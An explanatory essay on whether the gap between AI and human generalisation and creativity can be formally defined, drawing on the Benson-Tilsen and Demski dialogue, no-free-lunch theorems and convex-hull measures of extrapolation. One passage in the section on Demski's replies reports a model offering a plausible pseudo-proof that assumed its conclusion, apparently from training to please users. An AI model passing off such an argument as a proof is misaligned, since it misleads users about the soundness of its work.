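# Can the gap between AI and human generalisation and creativity be formally defined and measured?

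## The claim that models generalise less well than people

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers build it by fitting a function with billions of adjustable numbers to an enormous quantity of human writing. Generalisation here means success on cases the learner has not met before. Many researchers hold that language models generalise less well than people, or that they lack a kind of creativity that people have. Others think the shortfall is small, temporary or badly described. Which view is right affects how soon AI might match people across the whole range of intellectual work, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

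Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this in a 2025 written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* The dialogue is nominally about when AGI will arrive, but much of it concerns generalisation. Benson-Tilsen could not see why colleagues were confident that AGI was only a few years away, and he gave three reasons not to read too much into what current systems can do.

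One part of the claim is that models do poorly on tasks that are truly novel or creative. Demski saw this when he discussed category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model. He found no flaw in its explanations while he used it as an interactive textbook, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a somewhat new way. Another part of the claim is that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing.

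The remaining observation is that one ability in a model is weaker evidence of others than it would be in a person. Benson-Tilsen asks what a person could do if they also had all of a model's abilities. Someone who had memorised every science textbook would presumably notice connections that no specialist notices, but models, which have most of that knowledge, make far fewer of them. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he writes that if a person speaks correctly about category theory, we can infer that they have a feel for the underlying objects and would recognise them in a new setting, but we can't infer this from the same sentences when a model produces them. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly writes that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in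 people, but not in AI systems.

Demski agreed that all three described the models of 2025. He and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about the cause, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing how knowledge gets into a model.

### How a language model learns

The developer cuts text into short pieces called tokens and gives the model a passage without its continuation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training.

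Demski describes how each later stage of training raises the limit on what a model can do. A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people write a lot about. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, uses a second model, trained to distinguish answers people like from those they don't, to adjust the language model towards the former. The limit is then what people can recognise as good. "Reasoning models", available since September 2024, write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the chains that lead to correct answers. The limit then becomes whatever someone can test, which Demski thinks is far above human performance.

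Researchers commonly treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which gives the probability of each possible example. In-distribution generalisation is success on new examples from that distribution, and out-of-distribution generalisation is success on examples from a different one. A forum essay, *Value generalisation 2*, mentions a standard illustration, an image classifier that should tell wolves from huskies. If the wolves in the training photographs mostly stand in snow, the classifier may learn to sort pictures by the brightness of the background. It will then do well on new photographs from the training distribution but label a husky in snow as a wolf.

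It's easy to see where the distribution ends in the wolf and husky example, but much harder with a language model, because the training data includes a large share of everything people have written down. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said this makes pre-training very difficult to reason about. Any given mistake might mean only that the data happened to provide little support for that case.

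Once training ends, the developer normally freezes the model's weights. The user then supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model computes a continuation from the prompt and the weights. The model can still learn from examples in the prompt. If it is given a few sentences in an invented code with their translations, it may translate the next one correctly. This learning in the prompt, or in-context learning, lasts only while the examples stay in the text the model is working from, whereas learning in the weights persists from one conversation to the next.

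Demski grants that a model can learn much less from its prompt than through gradient descent. He borrows two terms from psychology. Crystallised intelligence is a stock of acquired knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. In one sense, a model whose weights no longer change has only crystallised intelligence. He expects this to matter less as prompts get longer and as models do more of their conceptual work in written-out reasoning.

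People have no such frozen phase, and one commenter on the dialogue argued that this difference, together with models' lack of long-term memory, accounts for most of what models can't do. Benson-Tilsen disagrees. In *Views on when AGI comes* he predicts that a model whose weights kept changing, under anything like today's methods, would still not pick up new analogies quickly or rework its concepts to fit a new context. He expects it would mostly learn what was in the new data.

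### Originary ideas

Benson-Tilsen calls what he thinks is missing "originariness". An idea is originary when a mind comes up with it independently instead of copying it. Every novel idea is originary on this definition, and so is an old idea that someone reinvents without copying it.

His example is a child's concept of a chair. He says children learn to think about chairs largely on their own, rather than mainly copying the concept from adults, and afterwards attach the word "chair" to what they already have. Language models instead learn about chairs from the sentences of people who already have the concept. On his view, practically every human child can form concepts this way, so it doesn't take genius. He thinks adults expand the frontier of knowledge by roughly the same mechanism, but the easy discoveries have already been made.

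Benson-Tilsen argues that training on text doesn't supply the same ability because the text contains the results of thinking but not the process that produced them. Mathematicians publish finished proofs, but not the failed ideas, false starts and many small moves that they dropped within a second of thinking of them, and mostly they couldn't if they tried. He also compares AI training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains by how whole lives turned out, while AI training mostly rewards short tasks that can be scored quickly, so he expects systems that are strong on short tasks and weak on slow, open-ended thought.

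This argument is about where an ability could come from, and it does not establish that the ability is absent. But Benson-Tilsen did make some predictions. He wrote that in the next few years, language models probably wouldn't independently come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their colleagues' concepts. He also thought they probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time using 300 times less training data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times).

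When a commenter later asked whether AI solutions to unsolved mathematical problems had changed his mind, he said that they had changed it very little and were hard to evaluate. He considers proving something new a much broader category than inventing a concept that others then take up. But if everything novel is originary, a new proof ought to contain at least something originary, and he still needs to explain why a new concept counts for so much more than a new argument. He partly concedes this, allowing that even "a new concept that mathematicians find interesting" may turn out to be a poor category.

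### Demski's replies

Demski first replies that models are a little creative, which is different from not being creative at all. He cites an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function. The model could then sometimes write the function's code, which appeared nowhere in that training. Demski considers this a small case of forming new knowledge by induction, while Benson-Tilsen thinks the model was attaching a label to mental elements it already had, which is the easy half of the chair story. We can't tell from the experiment who is right, because a model that writes Python must have been trained on a lot of Python beforehand.

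Demski also doubts that the weaknesses are fundamental. He thinks they might come from the models' size or from developers' priorities. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, and he compares present models to a parrot that has read the whole internet. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters, and with some changes to the design they have reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed and asked whether this meant the models do much worse. Demski answered that he used to think this kind of network has to memorise many cases where a human makes one generalisation, and that this view would have ruled out even GPT-2's level on so little text. The result does seem to count against that view, but his further suggestion that a bigger effort could reach the level of GPT-4 or beyond on human-scale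 data is a conjecture.

The fault might instead lie in what developers reward. When Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, he typically got a plausible argument that assumed what it was meant to prove. That example is now dated, since *Hurtling through 2026* reports perfect AI scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and machine-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions. Demski suspected that training had pushed the model so hard towards giving users what they ask for that it produced something resembling a proof even when it had none. Better training could correct that without any new theory of intelligence. But he did not rule out that models interpolate well between things they have seen and extrapolate badly beyond them.

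Demski's last reply would hold even if Benson-Tilsen were right about creativity. AI companies are concentrating on programming and on agents that carry out long tasks, which are the abilities that speed up AI research. Demski thinks the field has long had more ideas than it could build. A professor may have a design that would take graduate students thirty years to implement. If AI cuts that to a few weeks, people can try all the neglected ideas and learn from the results. He says that even a system that only drew out the consequences of what humans already know (the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, as the dialogue calls it) could be dangerous.

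Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI will speed up research somewhat, but doubts that it will more than double the pace of the research that leads to AGI. He has in mind ideas that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once, and giving researchers more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more of them.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen recognised that both their positions depend on whether "the important stuff" is adequately present both in the training data and in the range of programs that near-term training could find. Neither showed whether it is. Demski worried that critics call "creative" whatever AI cannot yet do. Benson-Tilsen worried about a "missing update": people had not learned that fluent conversation needs less general intelligence than everyone had assumed.

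### What the forecasts depend on

At the start of the exchange, Benson-Tilsen reported Demski's forecast as "around 50%" for "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence by 2029". They later discussed a figure of 60% for AGI by 2030. By the end, Demski had gone through the steps needed for an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate) before 2030, and wrote that he was "down to something like 30% as opposed to my earlier 50%".

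Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies leads to AGI by 2030 at "<4%", and said it is obviously above 0.1%. In the comments he said the probabilities he had repeatedly stated were "around 1% or .5%". *Views on when AGI comes* gives AGI a 3%-10% chance of arriving in the next "10-15ish years" and another 40%-45% over the "45ish years" after that, with a median of "2075ish". He warns there that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

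These numbers don't all refer to the same event. Demski prefers "SI" or "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for the dangerous kind of system and is willing to call present systems AGI. Benson-Tilsen rejects that usage because it assumes half of what they are arguing about. The two also disagree less about scaling alone than their headline figures suggest. If only the size of training runs changed before July 2030, Demski would give superintelligence at most a 10% chance of arriving by then. Most of his probability comes from the prospect of new methods being developed with AI's help.

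Other people's forecasts use generalisation in much the same way. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, argued that if language models cannot reason in novel situations, and neither scale nor additional software can compensate, then dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. If there is no such barrier, a few more rounds of scaling might produce an AI that can do an AI researcher's work. Four months later, the author added that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had done much better on the planning puzzles used as evidence in the post, and that readers should consider it significantly more likely that the models are capable of general reasoning. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* separates the questions more carefully, asking whether the models are already generally intelligent, whether the present approach could get there, and, if the answer to both is no, whether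 they could automate AI research anyway. Someone could agree with Benson-Tilsen on the first two questions and Demski on the third, and therefore expect rapid change.

### Similar claims in other words

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the public tests. His complaint is about how far practice at one thing carries over to another, which has no obvious bearing on who first thought of an idea.

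*Value generalisation 2* says that models lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people pursue a goal through a novel situation without losing track of what is going on. It particularly emphasises the ability to notice that a situation does not fit one's concepts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities and reject a single scale from less to more intelligent. They would agree with Benson-Tilsen that this profile of abilities is unlike a human's, but they need not agree that models are worse overall.

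The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the latest in a series of puzzle tests for AI. According to the paper, models without a reasoning stage can only memorise and perform "interpolative retrieval" of patterns from their training data, while reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence" that still depends on knowledge of the domain. The foundation measures how efficiently a system adapts to a puzzle it has never seen. But the puzzles are designed for solvers who already have certain basic concepts, such as that objects persist and that things can be inside or outside one another. So even if a model became as quick as a person on every puzzle, Benson-Tilsen could still ask where it got the concept of an object.

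## Why the difference is hard to state precisely

If one player of a new puzzle already has the concept of an object and another has to form it during the game, the difference in their scores isn't a difference in how well they learn. A comparison between people and models therefore has to state what each side has already met, which tasks count, and how much each side may spend on them. Written out, the capability gap is

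G(Q, H, M, B) = human score(Q, H, B) − model score(Q, M, B)

Q is the task distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible task. H is everything the person has experienced, and M is everything the developers trained the model on. B is the budget of time, money or computation. G is positive when people score higher than the model on average over tasks drawn at random from Q. People who say that models generalise worse than humans usually don't specify Q, H, M or B, but changing any one of them can reverse the sign of G.

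Suppose a student who has studied Welsh for a year and a model trained on plenty of Welsh text each have a day to translate a Welsh contract into English. The model will probably do better, so G is negative. If a professional translator replaces the student, G may become positive, but it is negative again if the professional gets only ten seconds for the whole contract. G may also become positive with the original student if the developers remove all the Welsh from the model's training data.

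Experimental evidence indicates that the choice of task matters in the same way. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for two to fifteen rounds, with some blocked in each round, and then names the biased one. To separate skill at choosing buttons from skill at drawing conclusions, the researchers computed how often a player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence they had collected. Any gap between that figure and perfect play comes from pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the player's shortfall comes from drawing the wrong conclusion.

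Perfect play wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, roughly the same as the best models, though people played a graphical version and models a text version with the same instructions. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. So for those several models, G is zero or negative if the task is to interpret evidence, and positive if the task is to gather it. The budget also mattered. When eight of the models reasoned at greater length, their losses from bad conclusions fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from bad button presses fell by only 3.0.

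The choice of budget can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific programming, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook it after about 31 minutes. These figures come from one-hour runs, and an agent told it had only ten minutes might have worked differently. It also isn't obvious what an equal budget would be. Fable used about six times as many output tokens per task as Astra but cost only a little over twice as much. People don't use tokens, and comparing them with AI at equal time could give a different result from comparing them at equal cost. The software around a model, called its harness, also affects the result.

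The text a model learns from affects its skills even when the amount is nearly the same. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models of the same designs trained on two collections of text, the BabyLM corpus and one called Britannica. With training steps matched, the BabyLM models scored 5.5 to 7.5 points higher on a test of grammar. The Britannica models mostly did better at keeping track of the things a text describes, so which group generalises better depends on the test.

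The formula also doesn't specify how to mark the answers, which can change the result. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compares a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model on mathematics problems. The DeepSeek model was 7.89 points behind under automatic marking, but 6.89 points ahead after a panel reviewed answers that the marking program might have wrongly rejected.

### Where the training distribution ends

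Researchers often try to control for what a model has seen by testing it outside its training distribution. But what counts as outside a set depends on the larger set being considered. Among the whole numbers, only the odd numbers are outside the set of even numbers, while among the real numbers, one half and pi are outside it too. Similarly, "outside the training distribution" might mean a reworded exam question or every intellectual problem that people will ever face. A model could do well on the reworded question and badly on the wider range of problems.

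The rulebook of a newly published board game appears nowhere in the training data, but dice, cards, turns and scoring appear there thousands of times. Whether the game is outside the distribution depends on whether we describe it as a rulebook or as a combination of mechanisms. We could instead define the boundary as the edge of the smallest convex region that contains the training data, but we would still have to choose how to represent a game as a point.

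The training distribution is itself partly an assumption, because developers have only a finite collection of texts, which many different distributions could have produced. A sentence nobody has written has probability zero under some of them and a small positive probability under others. Farquhar and Gal's *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* criticises the standard definition, which counts test data as out-of-distribution whenever their distribution differs from the training one. Under this definition, a test set with slightly more pictures of cats than the training set would qualify. The paper distinguishes four kinds of data that researchers have all called out-of-distribution (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warns that progress on one may not carry over to the others.

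Researchers can draw a clean boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if they control both the training data and the test. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then tested it on stories with typing errors. The original stories should contain practically no errors, so the model had almost certainly never seen one. The researchers could also control how far the test departed from the training data by changing the percentage of misspelt words. The drawback is that the result is about a model trained only on children's stories.

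Outsiders mostly don't know what data a frontier model was trained on. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, lists this as one obstacle to using the method on large language models. It also notes that these models are trained in several phases, which makes the reference distribution ambiguous. A problem might be unlike anything in the pre-training text but very similar to the exercises the developer used for reinforcement learning, and only the developer could check.

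*OODBench* (2026) uses an indirect method to judge whether its test pictures are unfamiliar to models that read both text and images. It measured how much the pictures overlapped with the accessible training data of open models, and estimated that the overlap was no more than 5% for at least 90% of these models. It then uses this estimate as a premise in arguing that the pictures are also unfamiliar to closed models. That is reasonable if the developers of closed models collect roughly the same data as those of open ones, but the method can't examine closed developers' private data.

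Human experience is also hard to measure. The BabyLM Challenge counts the words a person encounters. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen counted books when he restated his prediction about training data, doubting that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40 could match the flagship models of 2025. Neither count includes what a child sees, touches and tries out, or what evolution built into the brain. I know of no agreed way to decide whether evolution counts as experience, which would mean people have had an enormous amount of training, or as part of the learner's design, which would mean they learn from very little. That choice changes whether people or models are judged to learn from less.

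### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Even if these problems were solved, a person and a model that did equally well on every task anyone could test might still behave differently on the rest. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for language models in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. They call the problem non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data don't determine a unique model.

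The difference is hard to state precisely because of how researchers measure the fit between a model's distribution q and the true distribution of text p. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all texts x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). Any text with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so two models can both have a perfect score and continue such a text in completely different ways.

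Their example is a tiny language whose sentences, such as aabb, follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and all the a's come before the b's. The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so it never occurs in the training data. A model could still obey the rule about numbers by adding "bb", which makes three of each, but nothing in the training objective favours that.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on this language. It kept the numbers equal on 43.7% of the rule-breaking prompts, and none before training. They then trained two more models with additional helpful or harmful examples. All three reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely on the rule-breaking prompts. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit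 the data equally well.

Real training data are so broad that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but the researchers extend the result to prompts that are very rare. They take an idealised distribution that can learn from examples in its prompt, and construct another that is as close to it as one likes but fails on certain long prompts. They do this by swapping the two most probable answers on those prompts and changing almost nothing else. The prompts are so rare that the swap barely affects the overall score.

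This proves that the deficient twin exists, though ordinary training might never produce it. Still, matching scores on familiar material can't establish that a model and a person would extrapolate alike. Confidence that they would has to come from knowledge of their inductive biases or from tests on unfamiliar material.

### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to explain a more basic difficulty with saying that one learner generalises better than another. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Each kind is tasty (T) or not (N). A rule for tastiness is a Boolean function on three bits, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions.

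A learner tries six of the eight kinds and finds out which are tasty. Four of the 256 functions fit those results, one for each way of labelling the remaining two kinds. The table gives the share of wrong answers on those two kinds for two guesses.

| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Error if the learner guesses N, N | Error if the learner guesses N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | ½ |
| N, T | ½ | 0 |
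| T, N | ½ | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The other two guesses also average ½. If all four completions are equally likely, every learner, whether a person, a neural network or a coin, averages ½ on the unseen kinds, so the gap between any two learners is zero.

Now suppose the completion N, N has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The learner who guesses N, N has an expected error of 0.2, and the one who guesses N, T has 0.5. If N, T has probability 0.7 instead, the two errors swap, although the learners have not changed. A claim that one learner generalises better than another therefore always depends on a weighting of tasks, even when nobody states it.

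David Wolpert, who proved the general theorems in the 1990s, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a learner does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it actually meets. Its expected performance is the sum, over all possible problems, of each problem's probability times the learner's performance on it. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several methods on held-back data and deliberately uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who uses the best one. Hardly anyone would choose the worst method, so scientists must be assuming something about which problems the world contains, but Wolpert notes that this assumption is quite difficult to write down.

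The obvious reply is that real problems don't resemble a uniform draw. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the uniform weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because however many bowls the learner has tried, the next is still a fifty-fifty guess. They see no reason to accept that assumption. A weaker theorem holds without it. For every rule that goes from data to conclusions, there is some situation where it fails and another rule succeeds. This means that no learner is best in every situation, but it doesn't imply that all learners are equally good.

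*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence about the real weighting. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, so data with a strong pattern have low complexity. Patterns are very rare in a uniform draw. At most one string of bits in 1,024 has a program even 11 bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets are usually far more compressible than that. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3 favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and larger versions did so more strongly. Networks designed for images could also compress the labels in tables of data unrelated to images.

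Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a universal preference for simplicity could let one algorithm succeed in all interesting domains. Wolpert answers that this merely assumes a particular weighting of possible problems. He is right about the logic, but that weighting seems a much better assumption than a uniform one.

The reply makes comparisons of people and models meaningful again, but it leaves open which tasks to compare them on. Gathering evidence and interpreting it are both ordinary, highly structured tasks, yet Guiomar and colleagues found that people keep their lead in only one of them. Any claim about the gap must still specify Q, and someone who cares about scientific discovery will choose a different Q from someone who wants to automate office work.

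### A person who knew everything the model knows

Benson-Tilsen imagined a person with all of a model's abilities to try to remove the difference in exposure between humans and models. Demski expects such a person to combine knowledge across fields in ways that the models of 2025 couldn't.

They describe slightly different people, though. Benson-Tilsen grants the person all of the model's performance, while Demski's human "knew all the things" the models know. On Benson-Tilsen's version, the person can never do worse than the model, because they have all of its abilities as well as their own. The gap therefore can't be negative, whatever the facts about intelligence. A model that also had every human ability would beat people for the same reason. The thought experiment is informative only about how large the person's advantage would be, and where.

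Demski's version is less one-sided, but nobody can run it. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 5,700 years to read a trillion tokens of English (at three-quarters of a word per token), and models train on many trillions. We also don't know how well human memory and judgement would hold up with that much information. The intuition that such a person would notice countless connections is a large extrapolation from people who know two or three fields well.

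Experimenters could approximate it by giving people a search engine or a library. That would give them access to facts, but Benson-Tilsen is interested in connections that occur to someone because the facts are already in their head. Experimenters could instead limit the model to a human level of exposure, as his prediction about books suggests, but they would still have to decide what to equalise. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* matched the number of sequences its models processed to within 0.03%, but the amount of distinct text still differed because some models had repeated their data more often.

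The most practical approach is probably to choose tasks where the difference in knowledge matters little. An experimenter can invent a domain, give humans and AI systems the same materials, and measure what they do with them. The button game comes close to this. But it compares learning within a small, new domain, while Benson-Tilsen's question is about what someone could do with the whole of human knowledge. Results from a small domain are relevant to that question only if the same ability is used in both cases.

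### The missing update and the god of the gaps

Benson-Tilsen's "missing update" would explain why people overestimate the models. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he grants that impressive behaviour is evidence of general intelligence, but thinks it is weaker evidence than people assumed.

Some invented figures show how much the update could matter. Suppose someone thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent before they talk to it. They also think a generally intelligent system would have a 90% chance of conversing fluently, and any other system a 1% chance. Fluent conversation then raises their estimate to about 91%. If they learn that the chance for other systems is 30%, the same conversation raises their estimate only to 25%.

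The figure of 0.3 is hard to learn because they would first need to know that some fluent systems aren't generally intelligent, and that requires a test other than fluency. Without one, one can conclude from any success that the task never needed intelligence. Demski compares this to the "god of the gaps", the theological habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, so that God's role shrinks with every new explanation.

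Demski also says the word "creative" is flexible, because there is no clear standard for where applying old knowledge stops and innovation begins, so critics can always call a particular innovation obvious in retrospect. Counting only what people have written down as human knowledge would make the definition of creativity too broad, since a calculator would then be creative whenever it multiplied two numbers that nobody had multiplied before.

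Demski nevertheless accepts part of the missing update. He had expected such fluent conversation to come with much more understanding, and was surprised when it didn't. His shorter forecast assumes that this expectation was right and that the other abilities are late, much as the first aeroplanes lacked most of what later ones could do. If that is right, the missing abilities should appear as models improve by roughly the current methods, whereas if Benson-Tilsen is right, models should become more and more fluent while those abilities stay far behind.

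To test this, researchers would have to name pairs of abilities in advance and check whether having one predicts having the other as strongly in models as in people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the necessary data. It compares the results of 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks with the original human data. Most models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's did. When asked to bet on their answers, most models always chose the same wager, including models that classified accurately. Models could therefore be accurate without the sense of their own reliability that usually accompanies accuracy in people. Larger models were not consistently closer to humans, which fits the missing update better than the idea that the other abilities simply appear later as models grow. But knowing when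 one is right is different from originality, and the study did not include the leading closed models.

Benson-Tilsen does not expect benchmarks to settle the matter, because he thinks they almost inevitably consist of the short, easily scored tasks that current training rewards. His own rough criterion is that a performance by current AI can have at most two of the qualities "interesting", "superhuman" and "general". A performance is general if it reflects understanding that really applies across domains. A single performance with all three qualities would refute him, but only if people could agree on what counts as general.

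Critics could answer the god-of-the-gaps charge by fixing their criterion before they see the results and applying it to people too. Judges could look at a mix of human and AI work, without knowing which is which, and say which pieces contain a new idea. If they dismiss an AI's result as routine but accept equally routine human work once they learn who made it, Demski's suspicion is justified. If they apply the criterion evenly and the AI work still falls short, the critics have found a real difference, provided the judgements measure creativity (construct validity).

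The optimists have a similar problem. An attendee at Demski and Benson-Tilsen's live debate compared it to whack-a-mole, because Demski proposes a fix whenever someone names a shortcoming but ought to expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Demski replies that AI companies can fail and try again as often as they like. That may be true, but it also means that no single failure counts against his view. But he does say that if nobody has seen "crazy stuff" by around 2028 to 2030, when he expects the rapid growth in computing power to run out, that will be at least some evidence against deep learning as a route to superintelligence. This test is imprecise too, because "crazy stuff" is at least as much in need of a definition as "creative".

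## Measuring extrapolation by distance from the training data

Demski accepted that models might interpolate well but extrapolate badly. Both words have exact meanings in geometry. Suppose a program learns to predict house prices from floor area, and the houses in its training data range from 40 to 200 square metres. Predicting the price of a 120-square-metre house is interpolation, because 120 lies between values in the data. Predicting the price of a 300-square-metre house is extrapolation.

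If the program also knows each house's age, every house can be plotted as a point on a chart of size against age. A rubber band stretched around nails at all the training points would enclose the convex hull of the training data. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new house falls inside the hull or on its edge. If all the large training houses are new and all the old ones are small, a large old house will probably fall outside, even though the data include houses just as large and houses just as old. Each further measurement adds more ways for a house to fall outside. In any number of dimensions, a point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

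For tabular data, the hull gives some indication of where predictions go wrong. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) ran three standard classifiers on 109 datasets and scored them separately inside and outside the hull. The best of the three, a random forest, had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside. The other two fell from 0.85 to 0.76 and from 0.82 to 0.78. These drops are fairly small, and Barbiero and colleagues warn that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than one inside it in a region with no training data.

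### How many examples would fill the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation almost never happens when data have more than about 100 dimensions. It cites a threshold from Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands in the convex hull of N training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it.

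At d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ samples. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, one for each of the three colour values at each pixel, so its threshold is about 10⁴⁵⁹ samples. CIFAR, a standard collection of such pictures, has 50,000 training images.

The formula gives too low a threshold. Bárány and Füredi proved a threshold of roughly this size for a different event, that none of the N points lies in the hull of the others. That event becomes unlikely at a much smaller N, because any one of the N points can make it fail. For a single new point, the probability of landing in the hull equals the average share of the ball's volume that the hull fills. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold for this as about d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ at d = 100. For points from a cube, it is about 2.14^d,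 or 10³³. These higher thresholds strengthen Balestriero's conclusion. All these results are limits as d goes to infinity, so they give only a rough scale at d = 100, and they assume uniform samples, which photographs are not.

Balestriero and colleagues therefore also tested real images, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR and ImageNet. They varied the number of dimensions by cropping each image to a central patch or by shrinking the whole image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and was negligible well before that number reached the full image's.

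The researchers also tested for interpolation inside the network. An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer uses that list to choose a category. The researchers took the 512-number embeddings of ResNet18, a common image network, trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random. For comparison, they also made embeddings by multiplying the pixels by random weights. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull.

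| Test images | Embedding | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| MNIST | Random weights | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| CIFAR | Random weights | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |
| ImageNet | Random weights | 81 | 48 | 22 |

An image outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside it on all 512, because a weighted average that matched all 512 would match those 30 too. Training didn't reliably bring test images inside the hull. For CIFAR and ImageNet, a network with random weights put more of them inside at 20 and 30 numbers than a trained one did.

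Nearly every correct answer from an image classifier is a successful extrapolation by this definition. The same is presumably true of language models, because they represent text with thousands of numbers. The claim that models only interpolate is therefore either false or based on a definition other than the convex hull.

The definition doesn't separate models from people either. Someone who takes in three glimpses a second for sixteen hours a day will have had about two billion by the age of thirty. In 100 dimensions, that is far too few for a new glimpse to be likely to fall inside their hull, so by this definition people extrapolate whenever they recognise a friend in a new photograph.

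### Near the hull, or inside it in another space

One reply is that test images are outside the hull but not far outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the closest weighted average of training images. Every test image was outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, which is roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter (13,621) and less than the average distance between two training images (4,838). Randomly shuffling the pixels of all the images made the distances orders of magnitude larger.

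Yousefzadeh concludes that classifying these images takes a moderate degree of extrapolation. Moving a test image to the hull visibly changes the object in it, so the distance isn't just noise. A sceptic could restate the claim as "models succeed only near the hull", which might well be true. But distance in pixel space is a poor measure of how new a picture is, because changing the wall behind a cat moves the picture a long way without changing the cat.

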